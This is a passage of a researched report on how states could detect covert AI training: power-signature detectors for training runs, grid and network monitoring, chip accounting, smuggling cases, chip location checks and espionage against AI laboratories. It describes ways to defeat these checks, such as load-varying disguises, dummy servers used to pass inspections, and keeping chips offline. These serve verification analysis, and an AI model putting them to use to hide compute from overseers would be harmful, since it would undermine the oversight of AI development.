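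| Kimpson | One H200 | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Can fail if the owner trains during the reference recordings | Probe and honest reference recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% detection with 1% false alarms | Missed up to 73% of five-minute windows, but caught at least 87% of runs over a day | Secure power meter at the site |

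The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with brief updates to a small part of the model. Of these tests, it is the closest to reinforcement learning, though a real run would update the model for different reasons and on many more chips. Their extra rule looked for the short dip in power during an update.

The whole-site simulation is the most relevant to a foreign observer because it doesn't require a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues divide the power record into overlapping 16-second slices and measure how strongly each frequency stands out. A training run's frequency drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so the software looks for a path that stays on a strong signal without jumping around:

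Score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of slices

A high score means a steady rhythm is probably present. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate, a harmless site checked every five minutes would set off about three alarms a day, so an analyst has to combine many readings before acting on them.

Seven of the eight disguises in the simulation failed, including one that cut training's share of the load to as little as 20 percent. The eighth, drastically varying the amount of work in each round, succeeded, but in small-scale tests it took 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well. The researchers acknowledge that a site with enough energy storage to flatten its load completely would erase the signal, but they did not simulate one.

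The simulated detector searched between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, but the most common rhythm Dominion measured at the real site was 0.2 Hz. The detector might have caught a weaker signal at a multiple of that frequency, and a user could extend the search to lower frequencies. Still, the mismatch is another reason to be cautious about applying the 96 percent figure to real sites.

### Who is using the site

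Recognizing a training run doesn't show whose model it is. A property company may own the building, a cloud provider may operate it, and an AI laboratory may rent the chips for its own use or on behalf of a government. Chinese laboratories also rent some of their compute, so the owner and the user may be from different countries.

Even the local utility may have trouble telling what a data center is doing. Ghosh and colleagues say the utility Dominion could not precisely classify the data centers it supplies, because a single transformer may serve homes and several different facilities.

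The cloud provider usually has the best records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that providers can already use billing data to identify customers who are likely to be training large models, because those customers rent many chips joined by a fast network. A contract may also name the customer and give the length of the rental. But the customer can sign through a shell company, or split a run among several providers so that no single contract looks large.

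Staff can help identify the user behind a shell company. Large training runs fail often and on-call engineers have to restart them, so those engineers' employer may be better evidence of who is using the data center than the name on the lease. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective in checking many kinds of claims about AI projects. Without an agreement, an intelligence service would have to recruit insiders itself.

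Network traffic can also connect a site to a user. Regular large transfers to a laboratory's other data centers would suggest that the laboratory is using the site, even if the contents are encrypted. Traffic from many unrelated addresses that rises and falls over the day would suggest that the site is serving customers. A laboratory can train its own model and serve the public from the same site, so analysts may need the contract or an insider to learn how the chips are divided between the two.

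### What a rival could infer from space, the grid and the network

Satellites tell the least about what kind of work a data center is doing. A thermal image can show that the site is running, but the cooling system's water and metal probably smooth out changes that last only a second or two, so a busy training site and a busy chatbot service should give off much the same heat. Large batteries might be a weak hint of training, since Choukse and colleagues recommend considering them for bigger training sites, but owners also install batteries for backup.

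Grid measurements can reveal a large synchronized computing job if the sensor is close enough and samples fast enough. Most of the Dominion site's swing in power traveled along one line, then spread out at the next major substation. The nearest power plant, with a capacity of 700 MW, showed no relevant response. A foreign intelligence service would probably need the utility's records from near the site, or a hidden sensor there.

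It would also need records with frequent enough readings. Dominion's specialized grid sensors report 30 to 60 times a second, but the ordinary control-room data that Ghosh and colleagues used arrives about every four seconds. At that rate, an analyst can't reliably measure a rhythm faster than one cycle every eight seconds, and all three rhythms at the Dominion site are faster than that. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) finds the specialized sensors highly effective for slow oscillations but less accurate for faster ones.

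Good grid data might also reveal a training run spread over several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, calculate how much of the variation at several substations comes from one shared pattern. If N sites vary equally and every pair has the same correlation, r, the formula is:

Synchronization index = (1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N

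The index is about 0.33 for three unrelated sites and rises to 0.8 if the correlation between the sites is 0.7. The same calculation shows which substations are taking part. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated grid with three AI data centers, and they assumed readings every second.

Other equipment can produce misleading signals. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes a May 2026 alert from NERC, the North American grid reliability organization, that lists AI training and electric arc furnaces together as the loads most likely to cause oscillations. Grid sensors can also make a site appear to have stopped working when it has only switched to its own power. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that about 3,800 MW of data-center load moved to backup supply after a single fault on July 22, 2026. An analyst watching only the grid could have mistaken this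 for many large jobs ending at once.

Traffic on a site's outside connections helps identify training mainly when a run spans several buildings. Training moves far more data between chips than serving text does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links outside it, which could still serve text but could not efficiently join a large training run. If all the chips are in one building, however, most of the training data traffic never leaves it, so low outside traffic is compatible with either a text service or a training run. Heavy, sustained traffic between data centers is better evidence of joint training, although the owner might only be copying files.

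Access to the data center's internal network would reveal much more. An intruder could read the chips' measurements, which an owner unaware of the intrusion would have little reason to fake. Records from the job scheduler, which assigns work to chips, could show which account was using them and for how long. An analyst could combine these records with file names and internal messages to tell a research experiment from a service for customers running on identical hardware.

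## Tracing chips from factory to user

An analyst who has no suspicious building to examine can start with the factories that make AI chips, count the chips that leave them, and work out who owns those chips. This requires no view of the rival's territory. If a large number of chips are unaccounted for, a covert project is possible, even if nobody knows where it would be.

### Why production is easier to count than buildings

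Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. A firm such as Nvidia designs the chip, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced designs. The finest circuit patterns are printed with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the processor needs, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. TSMC then does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Companies such as Super Micro build the packaged chips into servers.

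Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. There are only a handful of factories to watch, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. Data from one production step can also be used to check another. For example, an analyst who knows how much memory the three suppliers shipped, and how much each AI chip needs, can calculate the maximum number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

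Chip tracing favors the United States because the main suppliers are American or based in friendly countries, and the US government can often get their sales records by asking. A Chinese analyst counting America's chips would have to rely more on company accounts, customs data and espionage.

### The unexplained remainder

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

Unexplained chips = chips produced − chips traced to owners

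Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to owners in China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

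Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but the numbers appear to be H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100e. It also equates nearly 300,000 H100e with about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies a little under 1.2 million H100e, close to the 1.12 million above. Both matches would be a strange coincidence if Koopmanschap and Barten were counting physical chips, because one of Nvidia's newer B200s is worth more than two H100s. The remainder therefore probably contains well under 4.5 million physical chips.

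The second match also suggests that the Chinese entry leaves out smuggled chips. They would then be counted elsewhere, either among the 3.36 million or among the 15.7 million whose owner is supposedly known, if that owner is a front company or has quietly resold them. A million H100e is therefore not a firm limit on what a state could hide.

The remainder is also the difference between two large estimates, so a small error in either can change it substantially. If the worldwide total is off by 5 percent, the remainder changes by a million H100e, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten think would stay unexplained. Epoch AI's own data-center report had put the total at only about 15 million H100e in late 2025.

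### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute and roughly what the American company xAI had at the time.

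Epoch AI reached this range by estimating the same quantity in two ways. The first method starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities had detected about 25 percent of the diverted compute, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10 percent, the true total would be ten times the known amount, and at 80 percent only 1.25 times. The median estimate from this method was about 530,000 H100e.

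The second calculation starts with the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors, which it put at 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100e. The researchers blended the two results, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. The blended median is still closer to the second figure because the long upper tails of both distributions pull it upward.

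Even if every allegation is true, known cases account for only about 43 percent of the median estimate, and the rest is inferred. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the known amount, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100 equivalents) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000). Epoch AI counted them separately because the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro indictment appeared to be a company other than Megaspeed.

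Charges announced on December 8, 2026 make this less certain. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that a Chinese businessman used his companies to hide that Super Micro orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some servers may therefore be counted in both entries. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were duplicates, the known total would fall to about 171,000 H100e. Other cases have come to light since Epoch AI's estimate, such as the one in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

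The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000, but this is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI took part of its market calculation from CNAS. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also reports a more direct check, which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied total stock of around 100,000 H100s. The paper warns that the sellers' stock figures are patchy and probably unreliable.

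The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would fill 66 sites of 10,000 each, and the full range would fill 29 to 160. Each site would draw roughly 10 MW or less, near the limit of what satellites reliably find, so a state could in principle keep all of its smuggled compute in buildings that satellites might miss. A single site holding the median amount would draw up to about 660 MW and be very conspicuous. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so a state using smuggled chips for one huge run would have to accept either more visibility or less efficiency. The 66 sites are only an illustration, and the gray market's many small sales suggest that the chips are spread among many unrelated buyers.

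### Which records exposed the known cases

Investigators found the main cases through different records, and the public usually learned about them long after the chips had moved.

| Case | Alleged or reported scale | Main evidence | When the chips moved | When details became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million worth sent to China | Criminal investigation, including surveillance video | 2024–2025 | March 2026 |
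| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips missing | Import totals compared with Nvidia's site inventory | 2023–2025 | Late 2025 |
| Shipments through Asia | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Trade data | 2023–2025 | September 2026 |
| Chinese universities and institutes | 56 chips worth $1.7 million | Government procurement records | July 2025–January 2026 | September 2026 |

In the Super Micro case, federal agents arrested cofounder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw on the day a court unsealed the indictment (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and two others sent servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, where the group had them repackaged and forwarded to China with false documents. Converge Digest reports that $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. In *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, Constantin (2026) reported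 one guilty plea and said that Liaw denies the charges. Super Micro said the indictment did not name it.

Singh, Freifeld and Nellis describe an allegation that the group also set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the machines already in China, to pass inspections. Surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to loosen labels on the real servers and move them to the copies. An inspector who only counted boxes and compared serial numbers would have found nothing wrong. Switching on a random sample of the machines would have been a much better test.

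The Megaspeed case applies the worldwide accounts' subtraction to a single company. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reported that police acting on an FBI request found no AI chips at the subsidiary. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

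Public company records gave an early clue that Megaspeed, a little-known cloud company, was growing unusually fast, but they were misleading about who ran it. Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) notes that the company's total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. The same records indicated that Alice Huang had given up her directorship and all her shares by November 2023. Singapore's government nevertheless identified her as chief executive and a key controller when it investigated the company in 2025, though it found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime.

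Officials suspected Megaspeed well before the public did. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and sent agents to the company in June, according to the U.S. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The dates when cases become public therefore overstate how long a government takes to notice them. Still, at least five months passed between the start of this investigation and the end of Nvidia's sales. A company buying on this scale could have acquired tens of thousands of chips in that time.

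The smaller cases reveal more about who uses the chips. For its report *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records. It found restricted chips included in much larger equipment contracts and supplied through companies without credentials. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, later reported similar purchases by universities under US restrictions.

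C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and its search of government records covered about six months. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a frontier model. These records are more useful for identifying military buyers and their suppliers than for measuring China's compute, and a buyer that wants to hide its purchases can stop publishing its contracts.

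An investigator can sometimes trace chips backward from a single machine. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia. That gives investigators a first buyer to question, but they could trace the server only once someone had found it in Shanghai.

These delays are a serious weakness when the goal is early warning. Documents that surface a year late can still improve an estimate of how much compute a rival has, but they would be of little use against a project that reaches a dangerous capability within a few months of buying its last chips.

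### Domestic chips, rented compute and old stock

Chinese-made chips are hard to count because their manufacturers don't have to open their books to foreign governments. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. An analyst can estimate output from SMIC's equipment and memory supplies, but a reliable count would require an agent or network access. The agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten envisage would require any factory that monitors could not track to stop production, but no foreign government can impose that on SMIC without China's consent.

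Even TSMC's chips can reach the wrong customer. CNAS reported in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei. A perfect count at the factory would have included those chips, but the records could have listed them under another company's name.

This gap was probably small until recently. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models that had been developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose training hardware was known. Only two had used Chinese chips. That evidence is now old, and tighter American export rules would give Chinese labs more reason to use domestic chips.

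Renting creates a different problem because no chips are missing. A Singaporean company can buy Nvidia chips legally, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese laboratory. Records of the chips would show the correct owner and location but not the user. Epoch AI leaves such compute out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally allow these rentals, subject to limits on use and checks on the customer. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026) mentions a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad.

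Renting also has drawbacks for a covert project, because the host government can demand the cloud provider's records or cut off access. A state that expected rivals to oppose its project would probably prefer chips on its own soil, at least for the final stage.

The remaining gap is the many chips China acquired before the export controls began or while a particular model was still legal. For example, it imported about 220,000 H100e of Nvidia H20 chips before Washington restricted that model in April 2025. Tracking new sales does not reveal where those chips are now. Even when the owner and location are known, the owner can move chips from a customer service to a secret project without buying anything. Chip accounting can put an upper bound on estimates of how much compute such a project could use, but it gives no warning when the chips are reassigned.

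### Checking a chip's location

One way to keep the accounts accurate after a sale is to have chips prove where they are. In the leading proposal, a server at a known location sends a message to the chip over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so that another computer cannot answer in its place, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which gives a limit on the distance:

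Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of that server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because signals in fiber-optic cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delays. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the connection may be poor. Near a border, the check works only if a server is close by.

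Smugglers can add delay but cannot remove it, so to make a chip in China seem to be in Malaysia, they would have to extract its key and use that key on a machine in Malaysia. It would be easier to keep the chip offline. Investigators would then have a reason to question the last registered owner, but they wouldn't know where the chip went. They would still need other ways to find a covert data center full of offline chips.

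*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges this approach the most practical when physical inspections back it up. CSET expects the cost to be manageable but not trivial, and the main benefits to be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that one organization keep track of every chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands. Without that record, a regulator could learn that a chip was in Malaysia but not whether it was supposed to be there.

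In early December 2026, US law did not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to use some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told one of the bill's cosponsors that it could do the tracking.

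Congressional leaders planned to attach the bill to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 4, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had agreed. The final text was not yet public.

The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and the department could settle for periodic audits instead of signals from the chips. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that predictable audits give owners time to move incriminating equipment, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case make that worry more credible. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not take effect until late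 2027. The requirement would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would apparently miss chips already abroad that stay with the same owner.

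## Human sources and cyber espionage inside laboratories

If a company moves its chips from a chatbot service to a secret project, satellite images and customs records may show no change, but some of its staff will know. People inside a laboratory can also report what its owner intends, how capable its unreleased models are, which experiments have worked and when the next training run is due to start. Intelligence services get this information by recruiting those people, eavesdropping on them or breaking into their computers.

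The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) illustrates how much a listening device in one room could reveal. According to the criminal complaint, meetings in one executive conference room at OpenAI often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress, the company's capabilities and priorities, and its dealings with governments. Satellite images and chip records provide only indirect evidence about most of these subjects.

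Even an excellent source can report only what the laboratory's staff know. Developers are often unsure how capable a model will be until they have trained and tested it, so their internal timetables may be wrong.

### Who can report from inside

A recruited employee is the most useful kind of human source, because they can answer follow-up questions and notice when plans change. A defector can speak more freely but loses access on leaving, and their knowledge soon goes out of date because AI methods change within months. Visiting researchers hear talks and gossip and learn who works on what, though few laboratories would give them access to an unreleased model. Whistleblowers usually go to the press or their own government, but a foreign service can read any account that becomes public.

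Seniority is a poor guide to what a source knows. An engineer who keeps a training run going knows its size and schedule but may not know its purpose, while an executive may know the purpose but few of the technical details.

Thomas Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes why AI staff might agree to spy. The traditional motives are money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who once recruited and ran agents for the CIA, adds that many people in AI are conflicted about their work. Some would respond to the argument that the United States must beat China. Others think that rivalry is trivial compared with the danger of AI itself, and would respond to the argument that only the United States can develop it carefully. A Chinese recruiter could presumably make the same argument about China to a worried American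 researcher.

Mulligan also thinks that intelligence officers may fail to recognize valuable information about AI, such as remarks about the performance of frontier models, incidents in which developers lost control of a system, new sources of training data or ways around export controls. An officer who doesn't know the vocabulary won't report such a remark if a source makes it in passing. Mulligan recommends basic AI training for every officer who runs human sources, with specialists at headquarters for the harder questions.

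### The Google and OpenAI cases

The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarizes the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. Over roughly the same period, he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founding another. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, within two weeks of resigning. He was arrested in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

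In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out all seven espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

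On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put the fine at $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) put it at $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned his company, Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

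The trade secrets in the verdict covered Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would be most useful to someone building a similar machine. They could also help a foreign analyst estimate how much computing power a Google building holds, since satellite images don't show what the chips inside can do. But they contained no model weights and would reveal little about what Google planned to train or when.

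Since the court found no proof that Ding meant to help China's government, the case is weak evidence of Chinese intelligence's skill. It is better evidence of the state of Google's defenses at the time, because an insider whom the judge thought disorganized kept the material outside Google's control for a year and a half and could still download it.

OpenAI found its suspected eavesdropper much faster. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, hid an audio recorder behind a television in the executive conference room around September 28, 2026. Staff found it two days later, and he was under arrest by October 9. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that cameras had recorded Alfozan nearly a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly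 accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

It is unclear whether any government was involved. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as reporting that prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with foreign espionage and that the US government had not said whether he acted alone.

Both cases became public because someone was caught with physical or digital evidence. An employee who copies nothing but remembers what colleagues say at lunch would be much harder to catch, and could still tell a foreign government a good deal about timetables and intentions.

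### Whether AI makes human sources more valuable

Some people expect AI to make traditional spying obsolete, mainly because it makes surveillance much cheaper. Security services already collect more camera footage and phone data than their staff can examine. AI can search all of it for people whose paths cross too often, including in recordings made long before anyone was under suspicion. A small mistake that nobody would notice today could later expose both an intelligence officer and their agent.

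Mulligan nevertheless argues that human sources will become more important. AI is making good technical collection cheap, which means many states will have it and each will gain less of an advantage from it. A human agent can still obtain information that technical collection may never reach, such as leaders' intentions or files on a computer with no outside connection.

He also expects states to flood their own communications with convincing fakes. In his example, a state adds ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value, and an agent who knows which conversations took place could identify the real one. If AI weakens encryption, officers and agents can go back to communicating without electronics.

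These arguments are about the value of an additional source, and Mulligan accepts that the number of sources could fall as that value rises. Both may well be happening in China. An agent in a Chinese laboratory could answer questions that satellites can't, but heavy surveillance makes agents harder to recruit and meet. The article is mostly about what intelligence services should do and makes few claims about current operations, so it doesn't show whether American access is getting better or worse.

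### What a network intruder could learn

An intruder in a laboratory's network can collect far more than a human agent could carry out of the building, and doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. The files they take determine what they can learn.

| Material | What it could reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and calendars | Intentions, deadlines, internal disputes, who works on what | People exaggerate and plans change |
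| Experiment logs | Which ideas work, and how much compute they need | Hard to interpret without knowing the project |
| Code | Training methods and new algorithms | Doesn't show how capable the resulting model is |
| Model weights | Abilities that analysts can test for themselves | Shows only the model that existed when the thief copied it |

Experiment logs are especially valuable because they can reveal algorithmic progress that a laboratory makes with the computers it already owns. Suppose the logs show that in June a model needed 1,000 H100e for 30 days to reach a certain test score, and that in December a new method reached the same score on the same chips in 15 days. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled in six months, although the laboratory has bought no chips and its building looks the same.

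Intercepting data outside a laboratory's network usually reveals less, because the laboratory can encrypt what it sends. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) warns that specialists might learn something about a model's design from a site's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

The most alarming public account of such intrusions is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They conclude that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and laboratory staff. During an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running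 joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

Harris and Harris also list publicly reported incidents. Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened sensitive data on the company's cloud servers, and a Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. Harris and Harris also link to an article about a hacker who obtained internal secrets from OpenAI, a breach that became public only about a year later. Perrigo adds in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the two were told of an attack on a leading American company's AI data center in which intellectual property was stolen. They did not name the company.

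OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its own security appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found the general picture believable. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already hacked into Nvidia's intellectual property and that Chinese intelligence services are far more capable.

Given Allen's argument, China can probably get into some American laboratories, and the public incidents show that its hackers have tried. The claims that it has penetrated all of them, and that states regularly steal weights, depend on anonymous sources and a heavily redacted document. None of the incidents above is a publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

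### Shared data centers

Shah and Feldman (2026) are more concerned about physical access in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. In colocation data centers, many companies rent space in the same building. They estimate that these make up more than 90 percent of public data centers and hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Contractors regularly replace equipment there, which gives a hostile tenant or technician opportunities for tampering that a remote hacker wouldn't have. Flaws in shared software can also let one tenant see into another's systems.

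Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its best model inches from a Chinese tenant that must obey Beijing's intelligence laws, but they name no case of this happening. Companies such as Google and xAI have built very large sites for their own use, so the warning probably applies more to smaller research clusters and to copies of finished models that serve customers abroad.

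Chinese companies face the same risk. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in data centers across Southeast Asia, where American firms are also looking for space. A Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia runs its work in a building that Beijing doesn't control, with local staff and perhaps an American company nearby. American intelligence would probably find that building easier to reach than a laboratory in Hangzhou.

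The US government has dropped several measures that might have helped. A 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers verify who was using their servers to train AI models, and a January 2025 rule restricted where companies could store model weights. Shah and Feldman call both effectively dead. Besides protecting American secrets, the customer checks would have given Washington better records of the Chinese companies renting American computers.

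### Access to American and Chinese laboratories

American laboratories recruit worldwide, their employees travel freely, and former staff give interviews and write essays. Harris and Harris recount how OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he criticized its security in an internal memo. He soon published a widely read argument that superintelligence might arrive before 2030. Any foreign analyst could get an insider's view of how fast the field was moving from it.

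Nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, according to one measure cited by AI Frontiers. Harris and Harris say the Chinese Communist Party uses people with family or financial ties to the mainland, including American citizens, as sources. Such ties may give Beijing a way to pressure someone, but they are very weak evidence that any particular person is a spy.

Screening by nationality would also hurt American companies. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a member of OpenAI's national security team had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them. Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than a decade, studied at MIT, worked at Meta and held a green card, so his record would have reassured most employers.

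China has been making its own researchers harder to reach. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The story relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, according to 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* ("China tightens control of key AI and chip talent, restricting even families' travel"), which relays another Bloomberg report.

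A public regulation took effect in China on September 15. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that the authorities can now stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on importing or exporting technology. People who commit offenses abroad can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after they return. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links the earlier restrictions on AI engineers to fears that Western companies were poaching them, so stopping foreign spies may not be the main purpose. Whatever their purpose, the restrictions make it harder for intelligence officers to meet Chinese engineers away from Chinese surveillance, because trips abroad for conferences and holidays now need approval.

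The controls might also help a foreign service a little. A list of who needs permission would show whom Beijing considers most important, and some engineers may resent the restrictions enough to talk. But a well-known scientist's withdrawal from foreign conferences is now a weaker sign of secret work, because the scientist may have failed to get approval.

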